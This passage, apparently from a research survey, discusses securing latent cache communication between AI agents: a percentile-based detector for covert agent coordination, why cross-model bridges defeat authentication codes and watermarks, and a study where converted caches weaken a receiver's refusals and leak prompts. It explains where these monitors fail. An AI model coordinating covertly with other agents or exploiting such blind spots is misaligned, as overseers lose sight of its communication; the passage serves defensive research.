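*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes an attempt to detect covert coordination between agents, one kind of unwanted content. Its detector learns what neutral exchanges look like and flags readings above the 95th percentile of neutral readings. By definition, one neutral reading in twenty exceeds this threshold, so the detector combines several measures before raising a strict alert. It can show that a message is unusual, but it may miss a false message that looks ordinary.

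### What a bridge would change

LCGuard, KVMARK and the specialist experiments all used copies of one model within each system. The detector in *Beyond the Transcript* allows for different model families. It uses neutral exchanges to fit an adapter that maps the sender's vectors to the receiver's.

A bridge rewrites every number in the cache, so an authentication code for the original can't match the converted version. The receiving system could check the code before conversion and attach a new one afterwards. It would then have to trust the bridge, because neither code shows that the conversion was correct.

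Whether a watermark survives depends on the bridge. If $k$ is a key, $m$ the watermark and $W$ a linear map, then

$$(k + m)W = kW + mW.$$

A verifier who knows $W$ can calculate $mW$ and look for that pattern instead, but the map may shrink or remove it. Draft-KV's maps discard most directions in the sender's keys, along with any part of the watermark in those directions. LCF-X averages over many tokens, so KVMARK's signs would largely cancel because they vary from token to token. In a nonlinear fuser, the converted pattern would also depend on the message. Beheshti and Xu call watermark survival across different models an open challenge.

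The filter that measured caches would need adjusting too. It compares each specialist with the others, and an honest specialist's cache might stand out only because a bridge converted it from a different model. LCGuard has a similar problem, since a bridge trained on ordinary caches may convert LCGuard's altered caches badly. One remedy would be to train LCGuard and the bridge together, with the adversary reading the cache both before and after conversion. Asif and colleagues leave systems of different models to future work.

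Conversion can also cause harm even without tampering. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested learned maps between different models and found that a converted cache can weaken the receiver's safety behaviour and leak the prompt. A correction on the receiver's side restored much of its tendency to refuse.
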